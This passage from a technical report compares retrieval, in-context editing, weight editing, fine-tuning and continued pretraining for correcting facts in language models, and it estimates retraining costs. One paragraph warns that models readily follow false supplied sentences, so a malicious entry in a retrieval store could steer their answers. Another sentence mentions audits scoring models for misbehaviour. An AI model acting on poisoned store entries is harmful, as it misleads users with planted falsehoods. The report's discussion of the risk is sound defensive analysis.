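The relevance check is there because closeness in meaning is only a rough guide to relevance. A sentence about the Prime Minister is close in meaning to a question about the Chancellor but doesn't answer it. Irrelevant text can also do harm. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites a 2024 study of six models in which adding a passage, even an unrelated one, led the models to give a different answer from the one they had learned in training more than 60% of the time.

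Step 5 is less common. Jung and colleagues added it because a model may still give its old answer a high probability with the new sentence in its context. The program measures how probable the old answer is without the new text and adjusts the score accordingly. This requires the model's token probabilities, so the step can't be used through a company interface that returns only finished text.

### Teaching the edit by example

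In-context editing puts worked examples in the input as well as the new fact. The best-known method, IKE, uses three kinds, which Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate with Apple products:

- A "copy" example states the new fact: the newest iPhone is the iPhone 17.
- An "update" example rephrases the question and gives the same answer: the latest iPhone in the generation is the iPhone 17.
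- A "retain" example gives a neighbouring fact that should stay as it was: the newest iPad is the iPad M5 Pro.

IKE picks its examples from a pool by how close their embeddings are to the question's, according to *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025). Its three kinds of example match the tests of reliability, generalisation and locality. Wang and colleagues distinguish the method from ordinary retrieval by its aim: retrieval supplements a model's knowledge, while in-context editing is meant to override it. The mechanism is nearly the same, though, since in both cases a program finds text and adds it to the prompt without changing the weights.

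More examples in the prompt do not always help. Nafee, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization*, compared several ways of building the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, using false facts from CounterFact. Their method, DR-IKE, trains a small network by trial and error to decide which "retain" examples to include and when to stop. FactPrompt, the simplest of the other methods, only puts "Imagine that" before the new fact.

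| Method | Gives the new answer | Gives it when rephrased | Keeps neighbouring answers | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactPrompt | 61% | 34% | 43% | 1.99 |
| IKE | 76% | 67% | 76% | 6.52 |
| DR-IKE | 89% | 81% | 66% | 3.81 |

DR-IKE's edits succeed more often than IKE's and take less time, but they preserve fewer neighbouring answers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that training rewarded the network only when the model gave the new answer, so the network learned to discard the "retain" examples that protect everything else. They changed the reward to subtract a penalty whenever a rephrased question fails or a neighbouring answer changes. On the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, this raised the share of neighbouring answers preserved from 41% to 63% and edit success from 87% to 91%.

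Even after that improvement, the model lost more than a third of the neighbouring answers. An edit made of text can affect neighbouring answers much as a weight edit can, but only while the text is in the input. LightEdit's fourth step is valuable because a question that matches nothing in the store goes to an unaltered model.

### Inspecting and withdrawing a correction

A correction stored as text outside the model is easy to check. An auditor can read it, see who added it and when, and compare it with its source. A weight edit changes a matrix with millions of entries, and nobody can tell which fact has changed by looking at them.

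An operator can withdraw a correction stored as text outside the model by deleting it. Undoing a weight edit is simple only if it was the latest edit and the operator kept a copy of the old matrix. After a hundred more edits, restoring that copy would erase those too. The operator could subtract only the unwanted change if somebody saved it, but every later edit was computed for a model that contained that change, so those edits may no longer work as intended.

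Pinter and Elhadad stress that a retrieval system can also cite the source of an answer and let the user decide whether to believe it. They admit that the citation may be misleading, because the words can come from the retrieved text, the model's weights or both, and telling these apart is an unsolved problem.

Text corrections work on models whose weights the operator can't access, which is why Nafee and colleagues studied only methods that need just a model's inputs and outputs. An operator who switches to a newer model can also keep the stored corrections, whereas weight edits apply only to the old model, so someone has to prepare the new one and make the edits again.

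### The price of each query

The model has to process the added text every time. By the rule that a model with N weights uses 2N operations per token, 200 retrieved tokens require 400N operations. With 8 billion weights, that is 3.2 × 10^12 operations, which adds 40% to the computation for a 500-token question and answer. A weight edit adds no computation per query, but preparing it takes computation at the start.

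The sizes of the two costs determine how many queries it takes before the edit uses less computation. The 44 million tokens per layer that Gupta and colleagues reported for MEMIT's original preparation also cost 2N each, so the size of the model cancels out:

44,000,000 ÷ 200 = 220,000 queries.

If 1,000 queries a day brought in retrieved text, the tokens added to those queries would take 220 days to match the preparation for one layer. The reduced preparation uses about 44,000 tokens, a thousandth of the original, so the break-even would come after 220 such queries, on the first day.

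The figure of 220,000 queries also depends on the assumed 200 tokens. It would rise to 2.2 million for a one-sentence correction of 20 tokens and fall to 22,000 for a 2,000-token document. Preparing five layers separately would multiply all three query counts by five.

The sum leaves out the work of making each edit. ROME's search for a new value takes up to about 6,000 token-passes at 4N each, or as much computation as reading 12,000 tokens. That equals another 60 queries, which brings the break-even for one edit with the reduced preparation to 280. For 10,000 edits at the same cost each, with the original preparation of one layer, the calculation is:

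(44,000,000 + 10,000 × 12,000) ÷ 200 = 820,000 queries.

That comes to 82 queries per correction. Retrieval would therefore use less computation than editing for an operator with many corrections that users rarely ask about, but more for one with a few popular corrections.

It also leaves out the search. The embedding network in Nafee and colleagues' system has 20 million weights, so it uses about 1/400 as much arithmetic per token as an 8-billion-weight model. But the program has to search on every question, including the great majority that don't concern any correction. A relevance checker adds more arithmetic because it must read the question again with each candidate correction.

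Caching can reduce the computation that retrieval requires. When many queries begin with the same text, a server can save the internal values it computed for that text and reuse them, so later queries skip most of that computation. This works best for a short list of corrections that always sits at the start of the input, and less well when the system retrieves different passages for each question.

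Whether retrieval or editing is cheaper, both cost very little compared with pretraining, so the cost of a full retrain gives an operator almost no help in choosing between them.

### Edit time against delay

Users notice delay more than the amount of computation. Ren and colleagues timed how long each method took to make an edit and to answer a query, with answers fixed at 50 tokens. Edits took longer the further a method moved from plain text. Storing a sentence was quickest, followed by storing an embedding, storing a model's internal values, and changing the weights. Changing the existing weights added no delay to later queries, while systems with an external store were generally slower to answer. No method did well on both editing time and answering time.

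The closest comparison used Llama 3.1 8B with 100 corrections. It tested SCR (selective contextual reasoning), a retrieval system from *Knowledge Updating?* (2025), against AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT that tries to keep each change from affecting what the model already knows. SCR took almost no time to add a correction, then 1.67 seconds to answer each query. AlphaEdit took 14 seconds per edit, and the edited model took 0.83 seconds per query. The edited model therefore saves 0.84 seconds per query, which makes up for the time spent on one edit after 17 queries.

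The 14 seconds cover only the edit itself. *LOKI* (2026) notes that its timings for MEMIT and AlphaEdit exclude preparation, which it estimates takes about 13 minutes for the first layer of Llama 3 8B and 33 for the tenth on an H200, a recent data-centre chip. The estimates for the older A100 are 34 and 75 minutes. The LOKI method avoids this step by deriving what it needs from the model's weights, and takes 17.6 seconds per edit.

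A larger store barely slows retrieval. When Ren and colleagues increased the number of stored facts from 100 to 1,000, the time per query rose from 1.67 to 1.75 seconds, and memory use stayed the same. An extra 0.84 seconds might annoy someone talking to a voice assistant, but hardly anyone would notice it in a tool that spends minutes on a legal search.

### The editors' reply

People who favour editing object first to the extra software that external corrections require. *K-Edit* (2025) notes that an edited model keeps its architecture and code, so software built around the original works without changes. A retrieval system needs a database and code to query it. One such system, MeLLo, also prompts the model to break a question into smaller ones and queries the database several times. *K-Edit* adds that such systems change how the model behaves on tasks other than answering questions. The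 extra software is a real burden for a firm that runs only a model, but a much smaller one for a firm whose product already searches documents.

Retrieval can also fail to fetch the right fact. In Ren and colleagues' tests with 100 stored facts, SCR gave the corrected answer 80% of the time when it fetched one fact per question and 97% when it fetched five, most likely because the right fact was often in the store but not ranked first. With 1,000 stored facts the figures fell to 76% and 91%, and fetching ten facts did no better than fetching five. The six-point fall when fetching five facts is a bad sign for anyone who plans to store a million, although Ren and colleagues call the performance robust. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) cites earlier work which found that strong models often invent an answer when the text they receive is insufficient, so a failed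 retrieval can be worse than none.

A model may ignore a correction even when the prompt contains it. Pinter and Elhadad concede this, citing tests in which GPT-3 often gave outdated answers despite receiving current information. Newer models follow the supplied text much more often. Jeripity Venkata asked five of them 450 factual questions, each preceded by a sentence with a false answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. When the models answered first and then received the contradicting sentence, these rates dropped to 85% and 84%. Well-known facts were harder to override. In the second setting, Llama 4 Maverick accepted the false answer for 85% of obscure facts but only 54% of famous ones.

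The objection is now much weaker for a correction that arrives with the question, at least when the model is a leading one and the correction is one clear sentence. It matters more in a long conversation where the model has already given an answer. The kind of fact also matters. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that facts that change over time or are in dispute are the hardest to override with text. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect but used mostly stable facts, such as who directed a film, whereas operators mainly need to correct facts that change.

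The same tendency to follow supplied text creates a risk for retrieval. All the sentences in that test were false, and the models answered according to them. A mistaken or malicious entry in the store would probably affect their answers just as easily, so the operator has to guard the store as carefully as the model.

Finally, a correction in the input leaves the old fact in the weights. This hardly matters for an outdated Prime Minister, as long as the new answer appears, but it matters a great deal for a private home address, because anyone who downloads the weights can query the model without the store of corrections. A weight edit at least changes what they download, but Hochman and colleagues found alternative paths for most facts, so the address may not be gone.

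## The case for further training instead of starting over

A developer who wants to correct a model can continue training it instead of repeating the expensive original run. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) calls continued pretraining more practical than starting over for updating a model's knowledge on a limited computing budget, and fine-tuning needs even less computing. If either works, further training would also bring most of the savings claimed for editing over a full retrain.

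### Resuming pretraining

The first obstacle is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually raise it quickly at the start of pretraining, then lower it along a cosine curve to about a tenth of its peak by the time the data run out. If p is the share of that descent already completed, the rate is

η = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min)(1 + cos πp)

A finished model therefore sits at the bottom of the curve, where new text changes it slowly. Raising the rate again speeds up learning but also overwrites more of what the model knew. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, tested a recipe that deals with both problems:

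1. Load the old model's final weights and reset the optimiser, the part of the training program that keeps running averages of past adjustments. (People who download a model often don't get those averages anyway.)
2. Raise the learning rate back to its original peak over the first 1% of the steps.
3. Lower it along the same curve, so that it reaches its minimum as the new data run out.
4. Throughout, draw a fixed share of each batch from the old data. This is replay, and it limits forgetting.

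The length of the second step hardly mattered. A higher peak made the models learn more of the new text and forget more of the old.

In their main comparison, Ibrahim and colleagues pretrained a model with about 10 billion weights on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a text collection from 2020. They then trained it on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer collection, and compared it with a model trained from random weights on both collections. They scored the models by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

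| Training | Loss on old text | Loss on new text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued, no replay | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| Continued, 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| Full retrain on both | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

With 5% replay, the continued model's loss came within 0.02 of the full retrain's, using half the training tokens. Moving from English to German was harder. In a model with 405 million weights, the loss on the old English text rose from 2.17 to 3.56 without replay. With 25% replay, it rose only to 2.33, and the average loss over both languages equalled that of a full retrain.

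These are good results for keeping a model current, but they don't show how well continued pretraining corrects errors. The full retrain in this comparison used all the old text, including its errors, whereas someone retraining to fix an error would first remove it from the text. Continued pretraining can't remove a false statement from text the model has already learned from. The new text has to outweigh it, and replaying old text may bring the statement back unless someone filters it out. Loss averaged over billions of tokens is also a very poor measure of whether one particular fact has changed.

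Later work has extended the test to more updates. *TiC-LM* (2025) trains a model in sequence on 114 monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive. In more than 150 experiments, models that trained only on new snapshots forgot much of the older ones, and replaying older data was essential to prevent this.

### How much it saves

The saving depends on how much new text there is compared with the old. Ibrahim and colleagues saved only half because their two collections were the same size. DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, describes a more typical case: 100 billion tokens of legal text for an 8-billion-weight model that had already trained on 15 trillion. By the 6 × N × D rule, the extra training takes

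6 × (8 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^9) = 4.8 × 10^21 operations,

against 7.2 × 10^23 for the original pretraining. That is 0.67%, or one part in 150, and the size of the model cancels out. Replay adds to it if the 100 billion tokens are all new. At 5% of each batch the share comes to 0.7%, and at a third of each batch it comes to 1%. An operator could run such an update every month for a year and spend about a tenth of what one full retrain would take.

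Continued pretraining still takes a great deal of computation to fix one wrong answer. A ROME edit takes roughly 2 × 10^14 operations, so the same amount of computation would cover 24 million edits. Continued pretraining therefore makes sense for adding a large body of new knowledge, but hardly ever for correcting a single mistake.

Choosing better data can reduce the computing that further training requires. In *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026), a model with 1.1 billion weights learned more from one billion selected tokens than from ten billion under ordinary replay. Because selecting the tokens also takes computing time, total GPU-hours (one graphics chip working for an hour) fell by a factor of 3.9 rather than ten. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a family of Portuguese-language models, includes the original pretraining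 in its totals and still finds the additional training cost-effective.

DatologyAI, a vendor, makes a counter-argument in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026). It holds that adapting a finished model looks cheapest only until the cost of running it is counted, and recommends mixing specialist text into pretraining from the start. That could save money if, for example, a smaller specialised model could do the work of a larger adapted one. The argument applies to a firm building a specialist product with heavy traffic, and much less to one that wants to fix some answers.

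### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning uses far less text than training from scratch. Suppose an operator writes 1,000 corrections of 50 tokens each and trains the model on them five times, for a total of 250,000 tokens. For a model with 8 billion weights, this takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 250,000 = 1.2 × 10^16 operations, or about 1.2 × 10^13 per correction. One ROME edit takes about 16 times as many operations as one of these corrections.

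Fine-tuning a model can take far less energy than pretraining it. Wang, Na and colleagues (2023), in *Energy and Carbon Considerations of Fine-Tuning BERT*, pretrained BERT, a small language model from 2018, and fine-tuned it for several tasks on the same machine. One pretraining run used as much energy as about 400 to 45,000 fine-tuning runs, depending mainly on the size of the fine-tuning data set.

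Memory is a bigger hurdle than arithmetic. For every weight it changes, the training program stores an adjustment and usually two running averages, which for 8 billion weights can take the total above 100 gigabytes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this. It freezes each original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change:

W_new = W + BA

A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix W holds 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold 131,072, or 0.8% as many, and only these need adjustments and averages. The arithmetic falls much less, from about 6N to 4N operations per token, because the program must still carry the error back through the frozen layers. After training, the operator can add BA to W, so the adapter need not slow down later queries.

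ROME's correction has the same form, with a single column and a single row, but LoRA finds its matrices by gradient descent instead of a formula.

Training only adapters can improve a model less than full training. *AQL-Lite* (2026) reports a test on five billion tokens, nearly all Arabic. Full continued pretraining took 121 hours and raised the average score from 66.9 to 73.6. Combining adapters throughout the model with full training of the last eight layers took 63 hours and raised the score to 73.2. Adapters alone did worse on all four benchmarks, though each figure comes from a single run.

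### Fine-tuning against the dedicated editors

Papers on model editing have long treated fine-tuning as a weak baseline. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that it did poorly because researchers were running it badly. The usual editing software trains on one correction until the model has learned it, then moves on to the next and never returns, so later corrections overwrite earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning shuffles all the examples and goes through the whole set several times.

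Yang and colleagues changed only this order, which raised the success rate of a standard fine-tuning method on Llama 3 8B from 75% to nearly 100% for 1,000 corrections. The model's general abilities still suffered badly. Averaging each adjustment over a batch of corrections limited the damage, and so did choosing a better place to train. They tried 160 places in Llama and found that training almost any of them could teach the model the new answers, which is a problem for methods that depend on locating a fact. Training the second feed-forward matrix in a late layer did the least harm.

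They then compared the tuned version with six editing methods on 3,000 corrections. These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B on a standard question-answering set. RLEdit is a learned editor. The unedited model scored 57.3 for general abilities.

| Method | Gives the new answer | Gives it when rephrased | General abilities | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 25.7 | 9.90 |
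| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7 | 12.31 |
| RLEdit | 66.7% | 59.4% | 57.4 | 0.58 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9% | 22.7% | 55.9 | 0.22 |
| Tuned fine-tuning | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0 | 0.27 |

UltraEdit's 35% is far below the 83% that Gu and colleagues reported after two million edits. The gap is probably due partly to scoring. Yang and colleagues made each model write its whole answer unaided, whereas the conventional test supplies the correct earlier tokens at each step.

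Fine-tuning also worked at scale. After 100,000 corrections, Qwen2.5-72B gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, and 57.6% of the time when the question was rephrased, while its score for general abilities fell from 64.8 to 62.5. Fine-tuning did poorly on CounterFact's altered questions, which put irrelevant text in front of the original question instead of rewording it. Llama gave the new answer to only 33% of them, and Qwen2.5-7B to 12%. Yang and colleagues report that training on similar examples largely fixed the problem.

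The comparison favours fine-tuning in one respect, because fine-tuning trains on every correction several times. If corrections arrive one by one, Yang and colleagues propose adding each to the earlier ones and training on the full set again. At 0.27 seconds per correction, a set of 3,000 takes about 14 minutes, and one of 100,000 would take seven and a half hours if the rate stayed the same. Saving corrections up for a daily or weekly run avoids repeating the training for each one. More seriously, the comparison measures general abilities but not locality. A model could keep its mathematics and reading skills and still name the wrong Chancellor after a correction about the Prime Minister.

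*Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for corrections written as free text. With well-chosen settings, fine-tuning beat the dedicated editing methods on all but one measure, and the paper suggests that poor settings may explain why fine-tuning failed earlier.

Yang and colleagues also tried training the whole model but dropped it because it performed poorly and damaged general abilities. The method that outperformed the specialised editing techniques changes one matrix in most models, much as ROME does, so it counts as weight editing by this report's definition.

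### From adapters to continued pretraining at Thomson Reuters

Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw legal database, tried several of these options in turn. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) draws on an interview with the company's chief technology officer, Joel Hron. The company began with commercial models and simple LoRA fine-tuning, which improved the target tasks but made other abilities worse. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) cites 2024 research in which the ability to follow instructions eroded first, a serious fault in a model for lawyers.

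The company moved on to continued pretraining of Qwen3.5-397B, an open model, and launched the result, Thomson, in August 2026. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes training on 200 billion tokens, about a third of them from the company's own documents, a third from synthetic text based on those documents, and a third from general replay data.

Unlike Ibrahim and colleagues, Chen and colleagues started with a model that had already gone through post-training. Resuming pretraining on such a model particularly harms the skills it gained from post-training. They tried LoRA, a lower learning rate and shorter runs. Each reduced the forgetting but weakened the learning of legal material about as much. After post-training, none of these versions beat a model that had skipped continued pretraining.

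What worked was to train hard and then take a weighted average of the new weights and the old ones:

W_merged = α W_new + (1 − α) W_old

Strong training with a small α beat gentle training on both legal and general tests. Post-training followed.

The model's other abilities declined in the early attempt with LoRA but were preserved in the later one, probably because the training data differed. The later test included a large share of general replay data, whereas training an adapter only on narrow examples does nothing to preserve the model's other abilities.

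Thomson averages 78.5 across the benchmarks, against 73.0 for the original Qwen model, and its legal average rose from 73.3 to 78.4. Coding fell from 43.9 to 39.9, and Chen and colleagues call it the only domain with mild forgetting, but their results also show general factuality falling from 76.2 to 73.7. That drop suggests further training may be a poor way to correct facts, although the benchmark doesn't test the material the company added. Thomson Reuters still uses retrieval, connecting the model to its databases. According to Lorica, Thomson handles only 5 to 10% of the model traffic in the company's legal assistant, CoCounsel.

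Chen and colleagues also used something close to weight editing. Before the continued pretraining, they made rank-one changes to the model's weights that altered how it handled contested political topics, then gave it a short round of preference training. This took 210 GPU-hours, compared with 87,842 for everything after it.

The final training run cost under $450,000, or at most about $5 per GPU-hour. Continued pretraining accounts for some 36,000 of those hours, and post-training for most of the rest. An operator who resumes pretraining on a finished assistant should expect to pay for post-training again. (The GPU-hours are a safer guide than the operation counts. Chen and colleagues estimate 2.5 × 10^23 operations for continued pretraining by assuming 85% utilisation, but with 17 billion active weights the 6 × N × D rule gives about a twelfth of that.)

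Thomson Reuters (2026) puts its total investment in staff and computing at $40 million. Chen and colleagues give the same total and attribute most of it to research, infrastructure and experiments that the company can reuse. The final run was therefore about 1% of the total, so comparing methods by training computation alone would leave out nearly all of what the firm spent.

### Waiting for the next model

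A developer can also leave the current model unchanged and correct the training data for its successor. If the successor will be trained anyway, replacing a faulty document with a corrected one of the same length adds no training computation. Adding a million tokens of corrected text to a dataset of 15 trillion lengthens the training run by one part in 15 million. Finding the faulty documents takes work, but the main drawback is having to wait for the successor.

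The gaps between releases have become short. According to Chen and colleagues, Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. But a correction can take much longer than these three to five months to reach users, because developers stop collecting data well before a release. If they stop half a year before, as with Llama 3.1, and release a model every five months, a correction would take between six and eleven months to reach users, depending on whether it was made just before or just after the cutoff.

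The argument also assumes that the successor starts from random weights. Release dates don't show whether it does, since a new version may be an old pretrained model with new post-training. Some developers do build on earlier weights. Ibrahim and colleagues describe how DeepSeek took an intermediate version of its DeepSeek-V2 model and continued pretraining on 6 trillion tokens, with 30% replay. Chen and colleagues expect to build later generations of Thomson increasingly on their own earlier ones. Such a successor inherits whatever its predecessor learned, so it is too late to clean the old data, and developers have to make corrections by training on new text.

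A firm that switches to a new base model has to redo its own training. Kardos-Nyheim says Thomson Reuters has changed the underlying model many times, and Lorica reports that C3 AI, a business software company, has repeated its process across five generations. Weight edits would not have carried over to the new models either. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that later fine-tuning generally weakens edits even on the same model.

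Defenders of editing reply that some errors, such as a wrong drug dose, can't wait. This is a strong objection to waiting for a successor model, and a fair one to continued pretraining, which used 128 GPUs for twelve days in Thomson's case. It is a weak objection to fine-tuning, which took under a second per correction in tests by Yang and colleagues. An operator could also block the wrong answer with a filter while preparing the correction.

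Their other reply is that many users can't train the model. Thomson took about three dozen engineers and scientists and up to 368 GPUs, which no hospital department will have. Outsiders also need other data to replay in place of the original training data. Chen and colleagues used a general mixture from DatologyAI, and a smaller organisation would have to find or buy a substitute. But a hospital that can run an editing method on a downloaded model can probably fine-tune one of the model's matrices on similar hardware. Such users lack the resources for continued pretraining, but they can still choose between editing and fine-tuning based on how well each works.

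## What a full retrain costs in money

Papers on editing call a full retrain prohibitively expensive but don't give a price. Anyone who knows roughly how many operations a training run took can estimate its cost. For the largest models, the estimate comes to hundreds of millions of dollars, which is far too much to spend on correcting one wrong answer but a small part of what a leading laboratory spends on computing.

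### From operations to dollars

Epoch AI estimates how many hours of chip time a run needs, then multiplies by the price of an hour. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give the group's formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is how many operations a chip could do each second if it never had to wait. Denain and Wu use 9.89 × 10^14 for Nvidia's H800, which matches the better-known H100 in peak speed but has slower memory and slower links to other chips. Utilisation is the share of that speed a run achieves, which they put at 15 to 35% for pretraining, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. For the price they take $1.50 to $3, the cost of renting a chip for an hour, which also pays for the electricity and the network. (Three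 dollars is not a ceiling, since Thomson Reuters paid up to about $5 an hour for its final run.)

A convenient size to price is 10^26 operations. California and New York both use it to decide which models count as frontier models, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). At 35% utilisation and $2 an hour:

- One chip does 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.35 × 3,600 = 1.25 × 10^18 operations an hour.
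- The run needs 10^26 ÷ (1.25 × 10^18), or about 80 million chip-hours.
- At $2 each, those hours cost $160 million.

Since 35% is the top of the range for utilisation, $160 million is a rather favourable figure. The other combinations give:

| Utilisation | Chip-hours | At $1.50 | At $2 | At $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 80 million | $120 million | $160 million | $241 million |
| 15% | 187 million | $281 million | $374 million | $562 million |

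So the same run could cost from $120 million to $562 million, even when the number of operations is known exactly. Smaller models cost proportionally less. In the next table, the low figure is based on 35% utilisation and $1.50 an hour, and the high figure on 15% and $3.

| Full retrain | Operations | Low | At 35% and $2 | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion weights, 600 billion tokens (the largest retrain by Ibrahim and colleagues) | 3.6 × 10^22 | $43,000 | $58,000 | $202,000 |
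| 8 billion weights, 15 trillion tokens (about Llama 3.1 8B) | 7.2 × 10^23 | $0.9 million | $1.2 million | $4 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | $46 million | $61 million | $214 million |
| A run of 10^26 operations | 10^26 | $120 million | $160 million | $562 million |

An edit that occupies one card for 15 seconds costs less than a cent at $2 an hour.

Reinforcement learning can make these estimates too low, because the text generation it involves uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Denain and Wu put utilisation for reinforcement learning at 5 to 20% in their main text but at 1 to 10% in their appendix. If a fifth of the 10^26 operations went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the bill would rise from $160 million to about $240 million. At 1%, that fifth alone would cost $1.1 billion. The conversion is therefore much more reliable for pretraining than for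 a model whose training included a large share of reinforcement learning.

A developer that owns its chips pays less than the rental price. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of the same runs both at cloud rates and as wear on purchased hardware plus electricity. The cloud estimates were about twice as high on average, so the $160 million run might cost an owner closer to $80 million.

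### What developers have disclosed

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has published an unusually complete price. Its technical report on DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, lists 2.788 million H800 hours and values them at an assumed rental price of $2, which makes $5.576 million. Pretraining took 2.664 million of the hours. The model has 37 billion active weights and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6 × N × D rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. At 35% utilisation the conversion predicts 2.64 million chip-hours, within about 1% of what DeepSeek reported. (The company did much of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format, so its chips ran further below their true peak than 35% suggests.)

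Commentators often quoted the $5.576 million as the cost of developing DeepSeek-V3, although DeepSeek states in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the design and data. It also excludes salaries. In 2025 DeepSeek put the cost of the further training that turned V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, at $294,000, excluding the cost of V3 itself. Most of these omissions are appropriate when estimating the cost of repeating a training run, since the research does not have to be redone.

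Most laboratories keep the amount of computation they use for training secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's pretraining record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used under 10^26 operations, and many considerably less. The count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion thread.

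At pretraining rates, most of the 2026 Claude models would cost less to repeat than the $120 million to $562 million worked out above, though heavy reinforcement learning could raise the cost. In the same thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov suggests that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. He assumes 3 × 10^26 operations for Fable 5.0, which would cost about $480 million at 35% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour. He expects Anthropic's next big pretraining run, planned for January 2027, to take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, or $2.4 billion at the same rates. These are one outsider's guesses, which he had just lowered after Anthropic's disclosure. The dollar figures are also based on H800s, and a laboratory would probably use newer chips that do more computation per dollar.

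Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in total in 2024 on the final training runs for its released models, including GPT-4.5. If that is right, none of those runs cost more than about $500 million.

### Repeating a run and developing a model

By the same estimate, OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing that year, so the $500 million was only about a tenth of the total. The rest went on experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data and other research, including models the company never released. Denain and Wu asked whether other developers divide their spending the same way. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish what they spent on research computing because they had just listed their shares in Hong Kong.

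Denain and Wu matched each company's reported spending over twelve months to the models it released in a twelve-month window one quarter later, because developers pay for training some months before a release. They used the conversion formula to estimate the cost of each model's final training run, including post-training. To account for uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times, varying utilisation and price, as well as the operation count where a company had not disclosed enough to determine it.

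| Company | Spending period | Research computing | Share on final runs | Final runs, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The last column is simply the spending multiplied by the share.

MiniMax's figure is the least certain, because much of it comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run might have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, but that is too low, because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's spending covers computing services from other companies but not the hardware it owns, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%. All three figures are shares of spending, and final runs probably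 account for a larger share of the computing operations, because they keep chips busier than experiments do.

Even with these doubts, the finding is strong enough to apply to retraining. At all three companies, final runs accounted for less than a quarter of spending on research computing. A developer that repeats its own run already knows which design works and how to prepare the data, so it avoids most of the remaining spending. Denain and Wu make a similar point about competitors, who could copy a leading model for a fraction of what it cost to develop. They found only weak evidence that followers do spend this way, since MiniMax devoted a larger share to final runs than OpenAI did but Z.ai hardly differed. The original developer is better placed than any follower because it does not have to work out the method from publications and rumours.

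Retraining a model costs less than the company originally spent on building it, although that larger figure is often quoted to make retraining sound impossible. Part of the original spending paid for knowledge of how to build the model, which the company still has if the weights contain a mistake.

### What else a repeat needs

After repeating pretraining, the developer must also repeat post-training, whose cost varies widely. DeepSeek reported about 5,000 chip-hours of post-training for V3, less than 0.2% of the total. Thomson Reuters, which did not pretrain from scratch, used more chip-hours for post-training than for continued pretraining. The developer can reuse its examples and reinforcement-learning exercises, so it mainly pays again for chip time.

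The new model also needs its own safety tests, because a model retrained from random weights will not behave exactly like the old one. Recent results from Anthropic give some idea of how much the starting model matters. According to 机器之心, four Claude models that entered post-training together scored between 2.67 and 3.19 for misbehaviour in automated audits, where lower is better. Those models differed in size, so two runs of the same recipe should differ less, but a developer could not assume that they would score the same.

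Cottier and colleagues found that pay for research staff, including the value of shares, accounted for 29 to 49% of the cost of developing four models, among them GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Hardware accounted for 47 to 67% and electricity for the small remainder. The two Chinese companies spent more on staff than on final runs. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of their accounts, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025 and Z.ai spent $72 million in six months, while their final runs cost $32 million and $27 million over a full year. A retrain would not involve most of these people. It would need a team to run it for some weeks, and possibly a larger one beforehand to find and correct the faulty data.

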